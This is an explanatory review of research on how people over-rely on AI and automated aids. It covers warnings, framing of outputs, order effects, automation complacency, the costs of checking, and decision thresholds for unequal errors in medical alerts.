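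The system's actual reliability clearly affected how often people followed its suggestions. They followed all of them when all were correct, 76% when three-quarters were correct and 52% when half were. These figures nearly match the share of correct suggestions because people could see the road for themselves and chose correctly in 98% of drives. They had little need for a description of the system, so the experiment was unlikely to detect an effect of wording on their choices. The failure wording was also still reassuring in the two conditions with higher reliability, because it described a low chance of failure.

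### General warnings

A warning can reduce errors without including a number. In their second experiment, with 198 people recruited online, Vicente and Matute told all participants that AI systems can reduce human error, and warned half of them that the systems can also be biased and make mistakes. On the samples the AI got wrong, warned participants made errors about 17% of the time and the others about 30%. After the AI was turned off, the rates were about 14% and 28%.

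In a third experiment, with 243 people, the same warning had almost no effect while the AI was on. Warned participants made errors on 32% of the samples the AI got wrong, and unwarned participants on 35%. People who worked without the AI from the start made errors on only 4% of these samples, so even warned participants did much worse than they would have without it. Both this result and the earlier one are imprecise, which may explain why they seem to conflict. An average that gives more weight to the more precise result suggests that the warning prevents about nine errors per hundred samples the AI gets wrong, with a standard error of about four.

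Knowing that the AI could fail was not enough to protect people. In the second experiment, 82% of participants who received no warning said they had noticed errors in its recommendations. The warning raised this to 93%, a much smaller change than the drop in copied errors. The warning may have made people more willing to act on doubts that most of them already had.

### Errors that outlast the system

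People can go on making a system's errors after they stop using it. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, found this with the same task. While the AI was on, its users made errors on 35% of the samples it got wrong, compared with 6% for people who worked alone. After the researchers switched it off, its former users still made errors on 18% of such samples, compared with 5% for those who had worked alone. Former users also tended to apply the AI's bias to new samples in which the two colours were equal, although it had never advised them on such samples.

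Users may have learned a wrong rule from the AI, or they may have stopped looking closely and needed time to start again. The carry-over to new samples suggests that they learned a rule, but errors fell by about half once the AI was off, as one would expect if some people were recovering their attention.

Whether a warning prevents this lasting effect is still uncertain. In the third of the newer experiments, former users of the AI made errors on 15% of the samples if they had been warned and 24% if they had not, compared with 6% for people who had never had the AI. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning gave some protection, because only the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never used the AI. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly, so this conclusion has the same weakness as the one about "20% wrong". The second experiment supports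 the conclusion better, since warned participants made fewer errors overall and the gap did not shrink after the AI was off. A warning did not clearly stop people in any of the experiments from applying the AI's leaning to samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells.

The researchers also varied the kind of error, so the AI's mistakes were false positives for some participants and false negatives for others. Participants copied false positives more often in the first experiment, as might be expected if missing a disease seems worse than a false alarm. Error type had no significant effect in the second or third experiment, but the difference in the third only just fell short of significance, so a modest effect remains possible. The participants were not clinicians, the disease was invented and nobody told them the consequences of either error. The result therefore does not show how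 professionals would behave where a miss has far worse consequences than a false alarm.

### A mild warning and a strong one

*Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) compared warnings of different strength. Volunteers at a British university were taught to recognise a few examples of breast cancers in X-ray images. On some images, a computer drew a red box around a suspicious area. The box sometimes marked healthy tissue, in some cases while a cancer lay elsewhere in the image. These wrong boxes led volunteers to miss cancers and to report cancers that were not there.

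In the first experiment, 20 people read that the computer-aided detection (CAD) boxes greatly help people to find cancers, and another 20 read that the boxes are likely to make them miss a cancer "if it is incorrectly used". The two groups made the same errors. In the second experiment, the researchers told one group to use the boxes and told the other that the boxes were often incorrect, adding, "Please IGNORE the CAD cues and DO NOT use them". The second group missed fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms when a box was wrong, and the two groups missed about the same number of cancers when a box was right.

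The evidence is thin, because each group had only 20 people and a few different answers could easily have made either result non-significant. The study also compared opposite instructions, so some of the gap may come from people relying on the boxes more because the researchers had told them to. When the researchers repeated the experiment with cancer in only 10% of images, the strong warning reduced false alarms but not missed cancers. Cancer is even rarer in real screening, and missing one is usually more serious than a false alarm.

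A hospital that buys a detection system could hardly tell its radiologists to ignore it. The instruction was reasonable in the second experiment because 45 of the 105 boxes each participant saw marked areas without cancer. If nine in ten boxes were right, the same message would be false, and a radiologist who learned this might take the next warning less seriously.

### Does a warning affect only the wrong outputs?

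People who read a general warning learn that a system makes mistakes, but not which outputs are wrong. Whether they reject only the wrong outputs depends on how well they can recognise errors.

A warning can reduce a person's over-reliance on a system and still make her less accurate. In the earlier example, a doctor is right 70% of the time and an independent system is right 80% of the time. In 100 cases they disagree 38 times, and the system is right in 24 of these and the doctor in 14. If she adopts the system's answer in half of all disagreements, and a warning cuts this to a quarter whether or not the system is right, she avoids 3.5 errors by following fewer wrong outputs but makes six new ones by rejecting more right outputs. To improve her accuracy, the warning would have to reduce her acceptance of wrong outputs by at least 1.7 times as much as her acceptance of right ones.

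In Vicente and Matute's task, a warning that made people rely less on all of the AI's labels, right or wrong, would still have looked like an improvement. People working alone made few errors, so when someone disagreed with the AI, the AI was nearly always wrong. Warned and unwarned participants did almost equally well on samples that the AI labelled correctly, but most of these samples were easy enough to label without help. The exception was the samples with 40% dark cells in the third experiment, where the AI labelled them correctly. People working alone made errors on 13% of these samples, compared with 3% for unwarned participants using the AI and 5% for warned participants, so warned participants kept most of the benefit.

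There may be another reason why a warning about marks on an image weakens the influence of wrong marks more than correct ones. Kunar and Watson point out that a red box draws the eye whether or not people trust it. If the box contains a cancer, they will probably see it. If it does not, a distrustful person is more likely to keep searching the rest of the image. A written diagnosis or a percentage does not direct attention in this way, so the reader must either believe it or do the work herself.

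Other evidence suggests that warnings can reduce reliance on all outputs. In Kim and Song's experiments, either accuracy figure made people less likely to accept the AI's suggestions in general. Vicente and Matute also cite Gaba and colleagues (2024), who found that people trusted a fair model less when a label warned them that it was biased. The clearest cases of a selective effect come from tasks where people could see the system's errors themselves. When people cannot see the errors, as with forecasts of who will commit a crime or fall ill, a warning will probably make them reject correct outputs too.

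### Recommending or describing

A system can advise people what to do, or it can only describe the case and leave the decision to them. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, tested both approaches on 438 clinicians and 516 other people. Each participant read summaries of eight calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and decided whether to send medical help or the police. The researchers told them to choose the police only if they thought the man might become violent. They varied the man's race and religion at random, so in the same emergency one participant might read about a white man and another about a black or Muslim man.

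Some participants had no AI, while others saw the output of a language model. For half of those who saw it, the model was biased towards suggesting the police for black and Muslim men. The output appeared either as a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or as a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence").

Without AI, participants treated the racial and religious groups alike. With recommendations from the biased model, the clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for black men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. For example, a clinician who would send the police to 40% of white men would send them to about 51% of black men. The other participants showed similar gaps, with odds 1.55 and 1.72 times as high. When the same biased model gave flags instead,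 neither the clinicians nor the other participants showed a significant gap.

Adam and colleagues conclude that descriptive flags let people keep their own unbiased judgment, but their figures for the unbiased model suggest a less favourable reading. The next table shows how much a suggestion of violence or police help multiplied the odds that a participant called the police, where 1 means no influence.

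| | Unbiased model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, recommendation | 2.74 | 2.82 |
| Clinicians, flag | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Others, recommendation | 2.87 | 3.82 |
| Others, flag | 1.18 | 0.99 |

Flags weakened the influence of the unbiased model as well. Non-clinicians avoided the biased model's influence largely because they barely responded to flags from either model. Clinicians responded somewhat to the unbiased model's flags but not to the biased model's, which may show discernment. The researchers suggest that clinicians found the biased model unreasonable because it called for the police more often.

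The calls had no agreed right answer, so the experiment cannot show whether people lost useful advice when they ignored the unbiased flags. The two displays also differed in more than wording. One group saw a recommendation for every call, but the flag group saw nothing when the model favoured medical help. The missing descriptions may explain some of the flags' weaker influence. An experiment that isolated the effect of wording would have to show the flag group a description for every call, such as "low risk of violence".

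A description also leaves more work to the reader than a recommendation does. A doctor who reads "Raised risk of cancer" has to decide how much risk justifies a referral, and two doctors may decide differently. "Refer this patient" makes decisions faster and more uniform, but a doctor who follows it also accepts a judgment about risk that she may not have noticed.

### Gains and losses

Framing effects are well established for choices that involve no algorithm. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment in which people thought a treatment was more effective when it was described as having a 50% success rate than when it was described as having a 50% failure rate. They also cite studies in which physicians chose surgery more often when they read survival rates than when they read death rates, so medical training evidently does not remove the effect.

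It is less clear that the effect carries over to an algorithm's output. In *Designing Human-AI Systems*, Sánchez Olszewski (2024) asked 750 people in Britain and the United States to act as recruiters and decide which students to invite to an interview. They saw each candidate's grades and work experience, along with an AI recommendation worded positively, negatively or neutrally. Sánchez Olszewski illustrates such rewording with a 90% probability of hiring someone worse than this candidate, which equals a 10% probability of hiring someone as good or better. The framing did not significantly influence decisions. The wording may have mattered less because participants had other evidence about each candidate.

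With chatbots, the user's own description of the odds can also change the advice she gets. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, tested this on seven language models, without human decision-makers. They wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal disputes, and asked each model whether the person should go ahead. One version of a question gave the chance of success, such as 60%, and the other gave the matching 40% chance of not succeeding. The model had to answer yes, no or uncertain.

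The models' answers differed in 32.4% of cases between the version that gave the chance of success and the version that gave the chance of failure. They switched between yes and no in only 0.63% of cases. Most of the other changes were from uncertain to no, or from yes to uncertain, when a model read the chance of failure instead of the chance of success. The rate of change ranged from 22% to 63% across models. Random variation between replies explains only a small part of these changes. In a follow-up test of three models with more conversational questions, the answer changed in about 7% of comparisons when the researchers repeated the same version, and in 34% when they compared the two versions.

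Three human raters scored the replies without knowing which version had produced each one. On a five-point scale, they rated replies to the failure version about 0.3 points higher for how much risk they conveyed, and also found them more directive. A patient worried about an operation may write that it has a 20% chance of failing instead of an 80% chance of working. If the chatbot then sounds more doubtful, she may take this as a second opinion that supports her worry, although her own wording produced some of the doubt.

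Zhang and colleagues found that when the question stated both probabilities, the answer changed in only 6.7% of cases, about the level of random variation, compared with 34.2% before. Telling the model to work out both probabilities itself only reduced the rate to 22.8%. Greater consistency does not make the advice better, since a chatbot can give the same poor answer to both versions, and most of the scenarios had no correct answer to compare it with. Sánchez Olszewski similarly suggests that recruitment software should either show both frames or use the same frame for every candidate. The second option would at least prevent the software from favouring a candidate through its choice of words.

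### Before or after the person's own look

The doctor may see the calculator's figure before or after she examines the patient. Kunar and Watson cite an experiment by Kunar (2022) in which people missed fewer cancers when the computer's marks appeared after they had searched the image than when the marks were there from the start. In Green and Chen's study of risk scores, the racial gap in the score's influence was also smaller when people made their own prediction first. Some organisations could ask people for their own judgement first as a safeguard, though this takes more time.

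Practising a task without an AI has a different effect from judging each case before seeing the AI's advice. Vicente and Matute had 99 people classify 40 tissue samples alone, then another 40 with an AI's advice. On their own, they misclassified only 7% of the kind of sample the AI would later get wrong. With its advice, they misclassified 37%, the same as people who had used the AI from the beginning. A doctor's skill and experience may therefore protect her less from an AI's mistakes than forming an opinion about each patient before she sees its advice.

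Order matters for written summaries too. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied the AI-written summaries of customer reviews that Amazon shows on its product pages. They asked 278 people to rate four products, such as a camera and a dog lead, on a five-point scale. Participants rated each product after reading the seller's description, again after reading either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and a third time after reading the other. The researchers edited each summary by hand into a positive and a negative version about the same features.

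Each source's influence is how far it moved the rating in its own direction. For example, if a negative summary lowered a rating from 4 to 3, its influence was 1 point. The figures below come from the study's statistical model and are for a person whose rating beforehand was average.

| | Summary before reviews | Summary after reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative summary | 1.48 points | 0.62 points |
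| Positive summary | 0.30 points | 0.15 points |

On average, a summary had more than twice as much influence when people read it before customer reviews as when they read it afterward. Reviews had about the same influence in either position, and more influence than the summary when the two conflicted. Wang and colleagues describe the first source as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. But anchoring should also have weakened reviews that people read second, and it did not. A simpler explanation is that a summary adds little for someone who has just read the reviews, whereas reviews give details that a summary leaves out. Giving the summary less weight for this reason would be sensible when the two agree, but less so when they conflict, because a summary of all the reviews should be better evidence than four of them.

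Negative summaries may have had a stronger effect because people give more weight to bad news, as earlier research on reviews found. Another possible cause is that people already liked the products after reading the seller's description, which would leave their ratings less room to rise than to fall on a five-point scale.

On real websites the summary usually comes first, and many readers may never reach the reviews that could correct it. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that people who see an AI summary above their search results are less likely to click on the links. Their own participants nearly always ranked the reviews as more helpful than the summary. In about 28% of cases they did so even though the summary had moved their rating more, while in about 5% they ranked the summary higher even though the reviews had moved their rating more. The researchers take this as a sign that people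 underestimate the influence of AI summaries. Some of the imbalance is unavoidable, because people who rarely rank the summary above the reviews can rarely overrate it. A source can also change someone's mind without being the one they found most helpful.

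## Why people stop checking systems that are usually right

A doctor who has just started using a cancer calculator may check every score against the patient's record. If she finds nothing wrong in 50 checks, she has a reason to check less often, and other patients are waiting. Some months later, someone enters an old blood test and the calculator gives a score that is too low. She accepts it, though she would probably have caught the error in her first week, when she was checking every score.

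Automation complacency is the tendency to stop checking systems that are usually right. Unlike the effects of agreement or wording, it depends less on the current output than on the system's past record and what else the person has to do.

### How checking fades

In Parasuraman and Manzey's account, people who supervise a machine usually have other work, and when the machine performs reliably, they move their attention to tasks that seem to need it more. If nothing goes wrong, they do the same the next day.

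Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe the decline in checking as a feedback loop. Each correct output raises trust, and higher trust leads people to check less. When checking less has no bad consequences, they cut back a little further. A failure starts a second loop that lowers trust and leads people to check more again. The researchers expected this second loop to be much stronger.

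But a failure can get people checking again only if they learn of it. A doctor who accepts a falsely low risk score and sends the patient home may never hear that another hospital found the cancer a year later, and so may remember the score as correct.

The less a user checks a system, the more accurate it looks, because she finds fewer of its errors. Suppose a calculator gives the wrong score in 2% of cases and a check catches three out of four errors. If she checks all of 1,000 scores, she will find about 15 errors. If she checks one in ten, she will find one or two, and she may conclude that the calculator has improved unless she remembers how few scores she checked.

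### When a check pays

A check costs time, and most checks of a good system find nothing. For the person who makes it, a check is worth its cost only if:

error probability × chance that the check catches the error × loss to the checker > cost of checking

Suppose a check takes £5 of the doctor's time, the calculator is wrong in 2% of cases, and a check catches 75% of errors. An uncaught error costs her £100 in extra work and awkward conversations, and it costs the patient and the health service £10,000. For 1,000 scores, the sums are:

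| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Errors that checking would catch | 15 |
| Cost of checking every score | £5,000 |
| Loss that checking would save the doctor | £1,500 |
| Loss that checking would save everyone else | £150,000 |

The doctor loses £3,500 by checking, so if she considers only her own interests she will skip the checks. Her patients and the health service would gain thirty times what the checks cost. Her employer could call her complacent, but she could reply that nobody pays her for preventing errors.

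The same figures give the error rate at which a check breaks even. That rate is 6.7% if only the doctor's losses count, and about 0.07%, or one error in 1,500 scores, if everyone's do. If the calculator's error rate is above 6.7%, checking it is in her own interest, and if it is below 0.07%, checking wastes time. Between the two rates, she is better off skipping the check, even though the losses to everyone combined justify making it. Improving a poor system can move it into this range.

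The doctor also has to estimate the system's error rate from experience. Under these assumptions, she needs about 60 checks in a row without finding an error to be 95% confident that checking is no longer worthwhile for her. She would need about 6,000 to be equally confident that it is no longer worthwhile for society. A single doctor might reach 60 in a few months but never reach 6,000.

The same reasoning applies to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer and may ask the user's permission before a risky step. Suppose an agent asks 50 times a day, one request in 1,000 would do damage, and reading a request properly takes 20 seconds. If careful reading catches half of the harmful requests, the user will catch one about every 40 working days, after about 11 hours of reading. Many people would start approving requests without reading them. But researchers cannot tell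 from the approval rate whether users are complacent, because a user who read every request carefully would also approve nearly all of them. They would need to know how many harmful requests users approved, or how long users looked at requests before approving them.

### Missed events and wrong instructions

Complacency can lead people to miss events the system does not flag (omission errors) and to act on its wrong outputs (commission errors). In *Automation*, a report for NASA's Ames Research Center, Skitka measured both types of error in students performing a simplified flying task.

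Eighty students each used a joystick to follow a moving circle on a screen, which took constant attention. They also had to press buttons when a gauge entered a red zone or their aircraft passed a point on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Skitka had told the students that the aid could fail in both ways but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

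The table shows the average number of correct responses. Skitka does not give the third-row figure for students without the aid, but it can be calculated from the total.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 occasions when the aid was wrong | 2.1 | About 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

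Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those without it. (Skitka elsewhere gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but missing 2.44 of six means 59%, and only 59% fits the total.) Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, although the instrument that contradicted the aid was on the same screen.

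The aid still improved performance overall. It increased correct responses by about 11 on the ordinary events and reduced them by about six on the others. But if the errors it caused were on average more than 1.8 times as harmful as the ones it prevented, the students would have done better without it.

Students underestimated the aid's accuracy, so too much faith in it doesn't explain the results. They thought it announced about 81% of events and gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure for both was 94%. Similarly, Vicente and Matute's participants copied an AI's errors although they knew roughly how often it failed. Among Skitka's students, those who gave higher estimates of the aid's failures made fewer errors, according to the correlations in her table, although her text concludes the opposite. Those who agreed that the aid had let them off-load responsibility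 made more errors of both kinds, but they answered this question afterwards, so some may have been describing what they had already done.

The students took part for course credit and faced no penalty for missing a gauge, so their loss from an error in the formula was close to zero. Looking away from the moving circle had a small drawback, so ignoring the gauges was not clearly foolish. Pilots have much more reason to care about errors, but they can also trust an aid too much. Manzey and colleagues cite an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which pilots used an aid that diagnosed ice on the aircraft. When the aid was wrong, pilots often followed it even though the feel of the controls contradicted it, and they did worse than pilots without an aid.

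### A second person on the crew

Many organisations ask two people to watch the same system. In Skitka's next experiment, 48 students did the flying task alone and 96 did it in pairs. In each pair, one person, the pilot, pressed the buttons, and both were responsible for noticing events.

Working in pairs had no significant effect on either kind of error. Across the whole experiment, crews averaged 1.85 omission errors out of a possible six (31%) and followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. If each member of a pair independently missed 31% of unannounced events, both would miss only about 10% of them, and omission errors would fall from 1.85 to about 0.6. With this many crews, a fall that large would almost certainly have been detected, but a smaller benefit might not have been.

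One possible reason is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when others share the responsibility. Skipping a check is more tempting when a second person is also checking, because one's own check is less likely to be the one that catches an error and the other person may share the blame for a miss. If both people think this way, together they can catch few more errors than one person checking alone.

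The experiment wasn't a clean test of this explanation, because Skitka gave the second student 75 multiplication problems to represent a co-pilot's other duties. This student was therefore distracted while checking, as many real co-pilots are. A pair in which one person only watched the gauges might have done better.

Some crews also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid, and some had been told in training that they must verify each one. Neither measure significantly reduced errors. Teaching students about commission and omission errors, and how to avoid them, reduced the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 but did not reduce omission errors. This difference makes sense because a wrong instruction gives a person something to verify, whereas avoiding an omission error requires her to keep looking when nothing has happened.

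### Looking without taking in

Someone who accepts a wrong output may not have checked it, or may have looked at the evidence against it and accepted it anyway. Manzey and colleagues distinguished these two cases by recording every piece of information that people opened.

In the experiment, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system on a spacecraft. When a fault occurred, they had to find the cause by opening readings such as tank levels and gas flows, and then order the right repair. Meanwhile, they had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared. Fourteen students worked without help, and 42 had an automated aid that diagnosed the fault. The researchers told the students with the aid that it was highly but not perfectly reliable, and that they should check its diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid was right about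 18 faults in a row and wrong about the next one.

Eighteen of the 42 students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Only one of the 14 who worked without the aid misdiagnosed this fault, so it was not especially hard to identify.

Seven of the 18 students who missed the error had skipped part of the check. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong, and then followed it anyway. The students who caught the error slowed down when the readings did not fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the students who missed it had looked at the readings without processing them.

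To test this, the researchers ran the task with 88 new students and stopped the simulation as soon as each had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis. They then asked what the student had seen. Of the 11 students who had accepted the diagnosis, six had not finished the check and five had opened everything they needed. Four of these five could not report the readings correctly, and only one knew that the readings contradicted the aid. Only four of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis had trouble recalling what they had checked.

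Three of the four who misreported the evidence said that the nitrogen flow was normal. It was far below normal, but it would have been normal if the aid had been right. Manzey and colleagues attribute the lapse to inattention, but inattention alone would leave a person with no memory of the reading, or with a random one. These students may have substituted the reading they expected, either as they looked or when they answered the question. That is close to confirmation bias, with the belief coming from the aid. Three people are too few to confirm this explanation.

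A log showing that someone opened a screen is therefore weak evidence that they checked the output. If a hospital logged whether its doctors opened a patient's blood results before accepting a score, it would have counted most of the 18 students as careful.

### What a single failure teaches

Half of the 88 students saw the aid fail once at the start of the session. Within each half, some saw five correct diagnoses before the final wrong one, and others saw 20. The table shows how many accepted the final wrong diagnosis.

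| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Of the students who had not seen the system fail, 20.5% accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 4.5% of those who had. The direction of the effect is fairly clear, but its exact size is not, because only 11 students in total accepted the wrong diagnosis. In earlier studies with this task, 21% to 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis.

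Students who experienced the early failure also checked the later, correct diagnoses more thoroughly, opening 97.4% of the necessary readings compared with 92.0% for the others. Their trust in the aid fell sharply and then slowly recovered, but their checking stayed close to complete for the whole session. A trust questionnaire alone would have wrongly suggested that the effect of the failure was fading.

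The results give less support to the other half of the account, in which a growing record of success gradually reduces checking. Students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses were no more likely to accept the wrong one than those who had seen five. Among students who had seen no earlier failure, those who had seen 20 were less likely to accept it, though the difference is only three people. The aid had always been right during training, so students may have settled into their habits before the session began. Two hours may also be too short for the effect to appear. Manzey and colleagues point out that such effects usually develop over months or years in real work, and their experiment can't show what happens over that long.

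The simulation also made failures unusually easy to notice. When a student ordered the wrong repair, a warning light stayed red until she corrected it. A doctor who wrongly sends a patient home or an official who turns down an honest applicant gets no such warning. Experiencing one failure may protect people well when errors are immediately visible, but it may hardly protect them in jobs like these.

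### Whether complacency is irrational

Some of the students' behavior was a sensible response to the effort that checking took. In the experiment with 56 students, those with the aid gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, but kept opening about 94% of the essential ones. Manzey and colleagues describe this as an improvement in efficiency. Students also checked less when checking was harder, completing 98% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91% for the most complex, some of which required them to intervene in the system and watch what happened.

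Students with the aid also made fewer errors overall. Students without it misdiagnosed about 9% of the ordinary faults, or 1.6 out of 18, in addition to the few errors they made on the final fault. Students with the aid made almost no errors on the ordinary faults and averaged only about 0.4 errors in all. Someone who looked only at the final fault would think the aid had done harm.

Whether someone counts as complacent also depends on the standard used. Following an idea of Moray and Inagaki, Manzey and colleagues worked out in advance which readings were needed to confirm each diagnosis, then compared these with the readings students opened. This is fairer than inferring complacency from a missed failure, since even a person who checks as often as she should will miss some. But this method counts every omitted reading as a shortfall, even one that wasn't worth opening.

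A student who opens a reading but doesn't take it in spends most of the time a check requires, with almost no chance of catching an error. Saving time therefore doesn't justify this behavior. It makes sense only if the purpose is to be able to say the check was done, for example because a supervisor will ask.

The formula also does not justify giving up checks altogether. It includes only the errors that a check may catch today, but checking also shows whether the system still works as well as it did. The maker may have updated the calculator, or a clinic may have begun to see older patients. A doctor who never checks will not find out, so she has a reason to keep making a few checks even when each one seems to take more effort than it saves. The case for calling people irrational is therefore strongest for those who never look and those who look without reading, while those who check less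 than others would like may be responding to who bears the loss.

### Reviewing an AI's answers today

Many people now have checking as their main task. Companies use AI to extract figures from documents or label images, then pay people to review the results. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of work with 2,784 people. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and decided whether a figure supposedly extracted by AI from each table was correct. The researchers had written the AI's answers themselves.

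The researchers varied three things at random. Some participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while others also had to type in the correct one. The AI's first three answers were either all right or all wrong. Half the participants could win a bonus for accuracy. They then measured performance on the other seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

People who had to supply the correct figure made fewer corrections and accepted more of the AI's errors. The requirement added work to disagreeing with the AI but not to agreeing with it. Someone who suspected an error could avoid that work by deciding that the figure was probably fine.

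In the 2025 preprint of the study, people who had to type in a correction were still slightly more accurate overall, judging 68% of the tables correctly compared with 66% for the rest. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. The difference in accuracy was no longer significant when the researchers allowed for participants' age, attitudes and other characteristics. Having to find a better figure may have stopped people from objecting when they could not say what was wrong. One figure was correct under a technical rule that few participants understood, and only 21% of participants accepted it.

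The value of the requirement therefore depends on which error matters more. If a missed error is much worse than an unnecessary correction, even a small rise in missed errors may outweigh the gain.

Participants missed some errors for reasons other than lack of effort. They caught 82% of figures with a misspelt or invented value and about 77% of those taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of those that broke one of the rules for what counted as a valid figure. In the formula's terms, checking the rule-breaking figures had a low chance of success however long someone looked, so greater knowledge would have helped more than greater diligence.

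In Beck and colleagues' study, three wrong answers at the start had no clear effect on how people treated later answers. This seems to contradict Manzey and colleagues, whose students became more careful after one failure. But those students saw a red light when they ordered the wrong repair, and Beck and colleagues describe no such signal. Participants who overlooked the early errors would have learned nothing from them. Those who noticed may already have been checking about as carefully as they could, because they had no other task.

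The bonus had no clear effect either. The most accurate 10% received £0.75 each, which averages 7.5 pence per person, or about 4% of the £1.95 that everyone received. This is too small to show that people would ignore a serious personal stake in the result. Participants may also have been doing their best already, as the researchers suggest.

Attitudes to AI made more difference. About a week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered questions about AI and automation, and those with more favourable views missed more errors. Their odds of accepting a wrong figure were about 1.4 times those of the more sceptical half, according to the regression table in *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025), a dissertation with an earlier version of the analysis. For example, if a sceptic accepted 35% of wrong figures, a person with favourable views would accept about 43%.

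The dissertation's table does not clearly support the published abstract's claim that attitudes were the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic factors. Some differences between demographic groups were larger than the differences associated with attitudes, as was the difference between the fastest quarter of participants and everyone else. The other three quarters had little more than half the fastest quarter's odds of accepting a wrong figure, and the slowest did about as well as those who were only somewhat slower than the fastest. Taking a little more time seems to have helped, with no further benefit from taking much more, but participants chose their own pace, so the time itself may not have been the cause.

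Sceptics were also more accurate overall, but this depended on how often the AI was wrong. In the dissertation's table, they also rejected correct figures more often. Suppose that sceptics accept 35% of wrong figures and reject 40% of right ones, while people with favourable views accept 43% and reject 37%. The sceptics then make fewer errors if four figures in seven are wrong, as here, but more if only 2% are wrong, because almost every figure is right and extra scepticism mostly produces unnecessary corrections. A company that hired sceptics to review a reliable system might catch more of its errors and still end up with less accurate data.

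A biased system is harder to check, because each output can look reasonable by itself. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which people chose between job applicants. They showed little bias when they decided alone, but they followed severely biased recommendations from a simulated AI about 90% of the time. A manager who rechecks one recommended applicant may find someone able to do the job. To see the bias, she would have to count who the system recommended over many vacancies.

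## Unequal costs of false positives and false negatives

Whether a sceptical reviewer does better than a trusting one depends partly on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Referring a healthy man to a cancer specialist causes him some worry and wastes an appointment, but sending home a man with cancer may lead to his death. A doctor should therefore refer patients even when cancer is unlikely, and how unlikely it can be depends on how the two harms compare.

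### The probability at which to act

Call the probability that a patient has cancer p. Let C_FP be the cost of referring a healthy patient and C_FN the cost of sending home an ill one, each compared with the right decision for that patient. If the doctor refers, she causes the first cost with probability 1 − p. If she does not, she causes the second with probability p. Referring is the better choice when:

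(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Rearranging gives:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, which is 50% when the two errors are equally bad and 1/21, or 4.8%, when a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Only the ratio matters, so the doctor has to decide how many needless referrals she would accept to avoid one missed cancer, but she doesn't have to put a monetary value on a life.

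Suppose a clinic uses a cancer calculator on 10,000 patients, of whom 100 have cancer. The calculator raises an alert for 90 of the 100 and for 891 (9%) of the 9,900 healthy patients. Of these 981 alerts, 90 are true, so the positive predictive value is 9.2%. In the table, a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, so a doctor should act when the probability of cancer is above 1/21, or 4.8%. Since 9.2% is almost twice that threshold, she should act on every alert if she knows nothing else about the patients. But a doctor who finds that nine alerts in ten are false may well overlook this and conclude that the calculator is useless.

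| What the doctors do | Healthy patients referred | Cancers missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on every alert | 891 | 10 | 1,091 |
| Dismiss half the alerts at random | about 446 | 55 | about 1,546 |
| Ignore every alert | 0 | 100 | 2,000 |

Doctors can bring the total below 1,091 if they can tell some of the false alarms from the true alerts. Each false alarm they dismiss lowers the total by 1, and each true alert they dismiss raises it by 20. Because there are about ten false alarms for every true alert, dismissing alerts lowers the total only if doctors are more than twice as likely to dismiss a false alarm as a true alert. If they dismissed half the false alarms and a tenth of the true alerts, the total would fall to about 826.

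The result also depends on how common cancer is. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women in North American breast screening. At 3.5 per 1,000, the same calculator would still catch 90% of cancers, but only 3.4% of its alerts would be true. That is below the threshold, so ignoring every alert would cost less than acting on every one (700 against 967).

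### What a user learns from false alarms

A doctor who starts using the calculator in the clinic with 100 cancers has a 38% chance that her first ten alerts will all be false, and a 15% chance that her first 20 will all be false. She learns of each false alarm when the tests come back clear, but she seldom learns of the ten cancers among the 9,019 patients without an alert. The errors she sees are therefore mostly false alarms, which are less serious than missed cancers.

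After many false alarms, people respond more slowly to later alerts or stop responding, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. If the doctor began acting on only about 9% of alerts, the share that had proved true, the total cost would be about 1,917, and the clinic would lose nearly all the benefit of its calculator.

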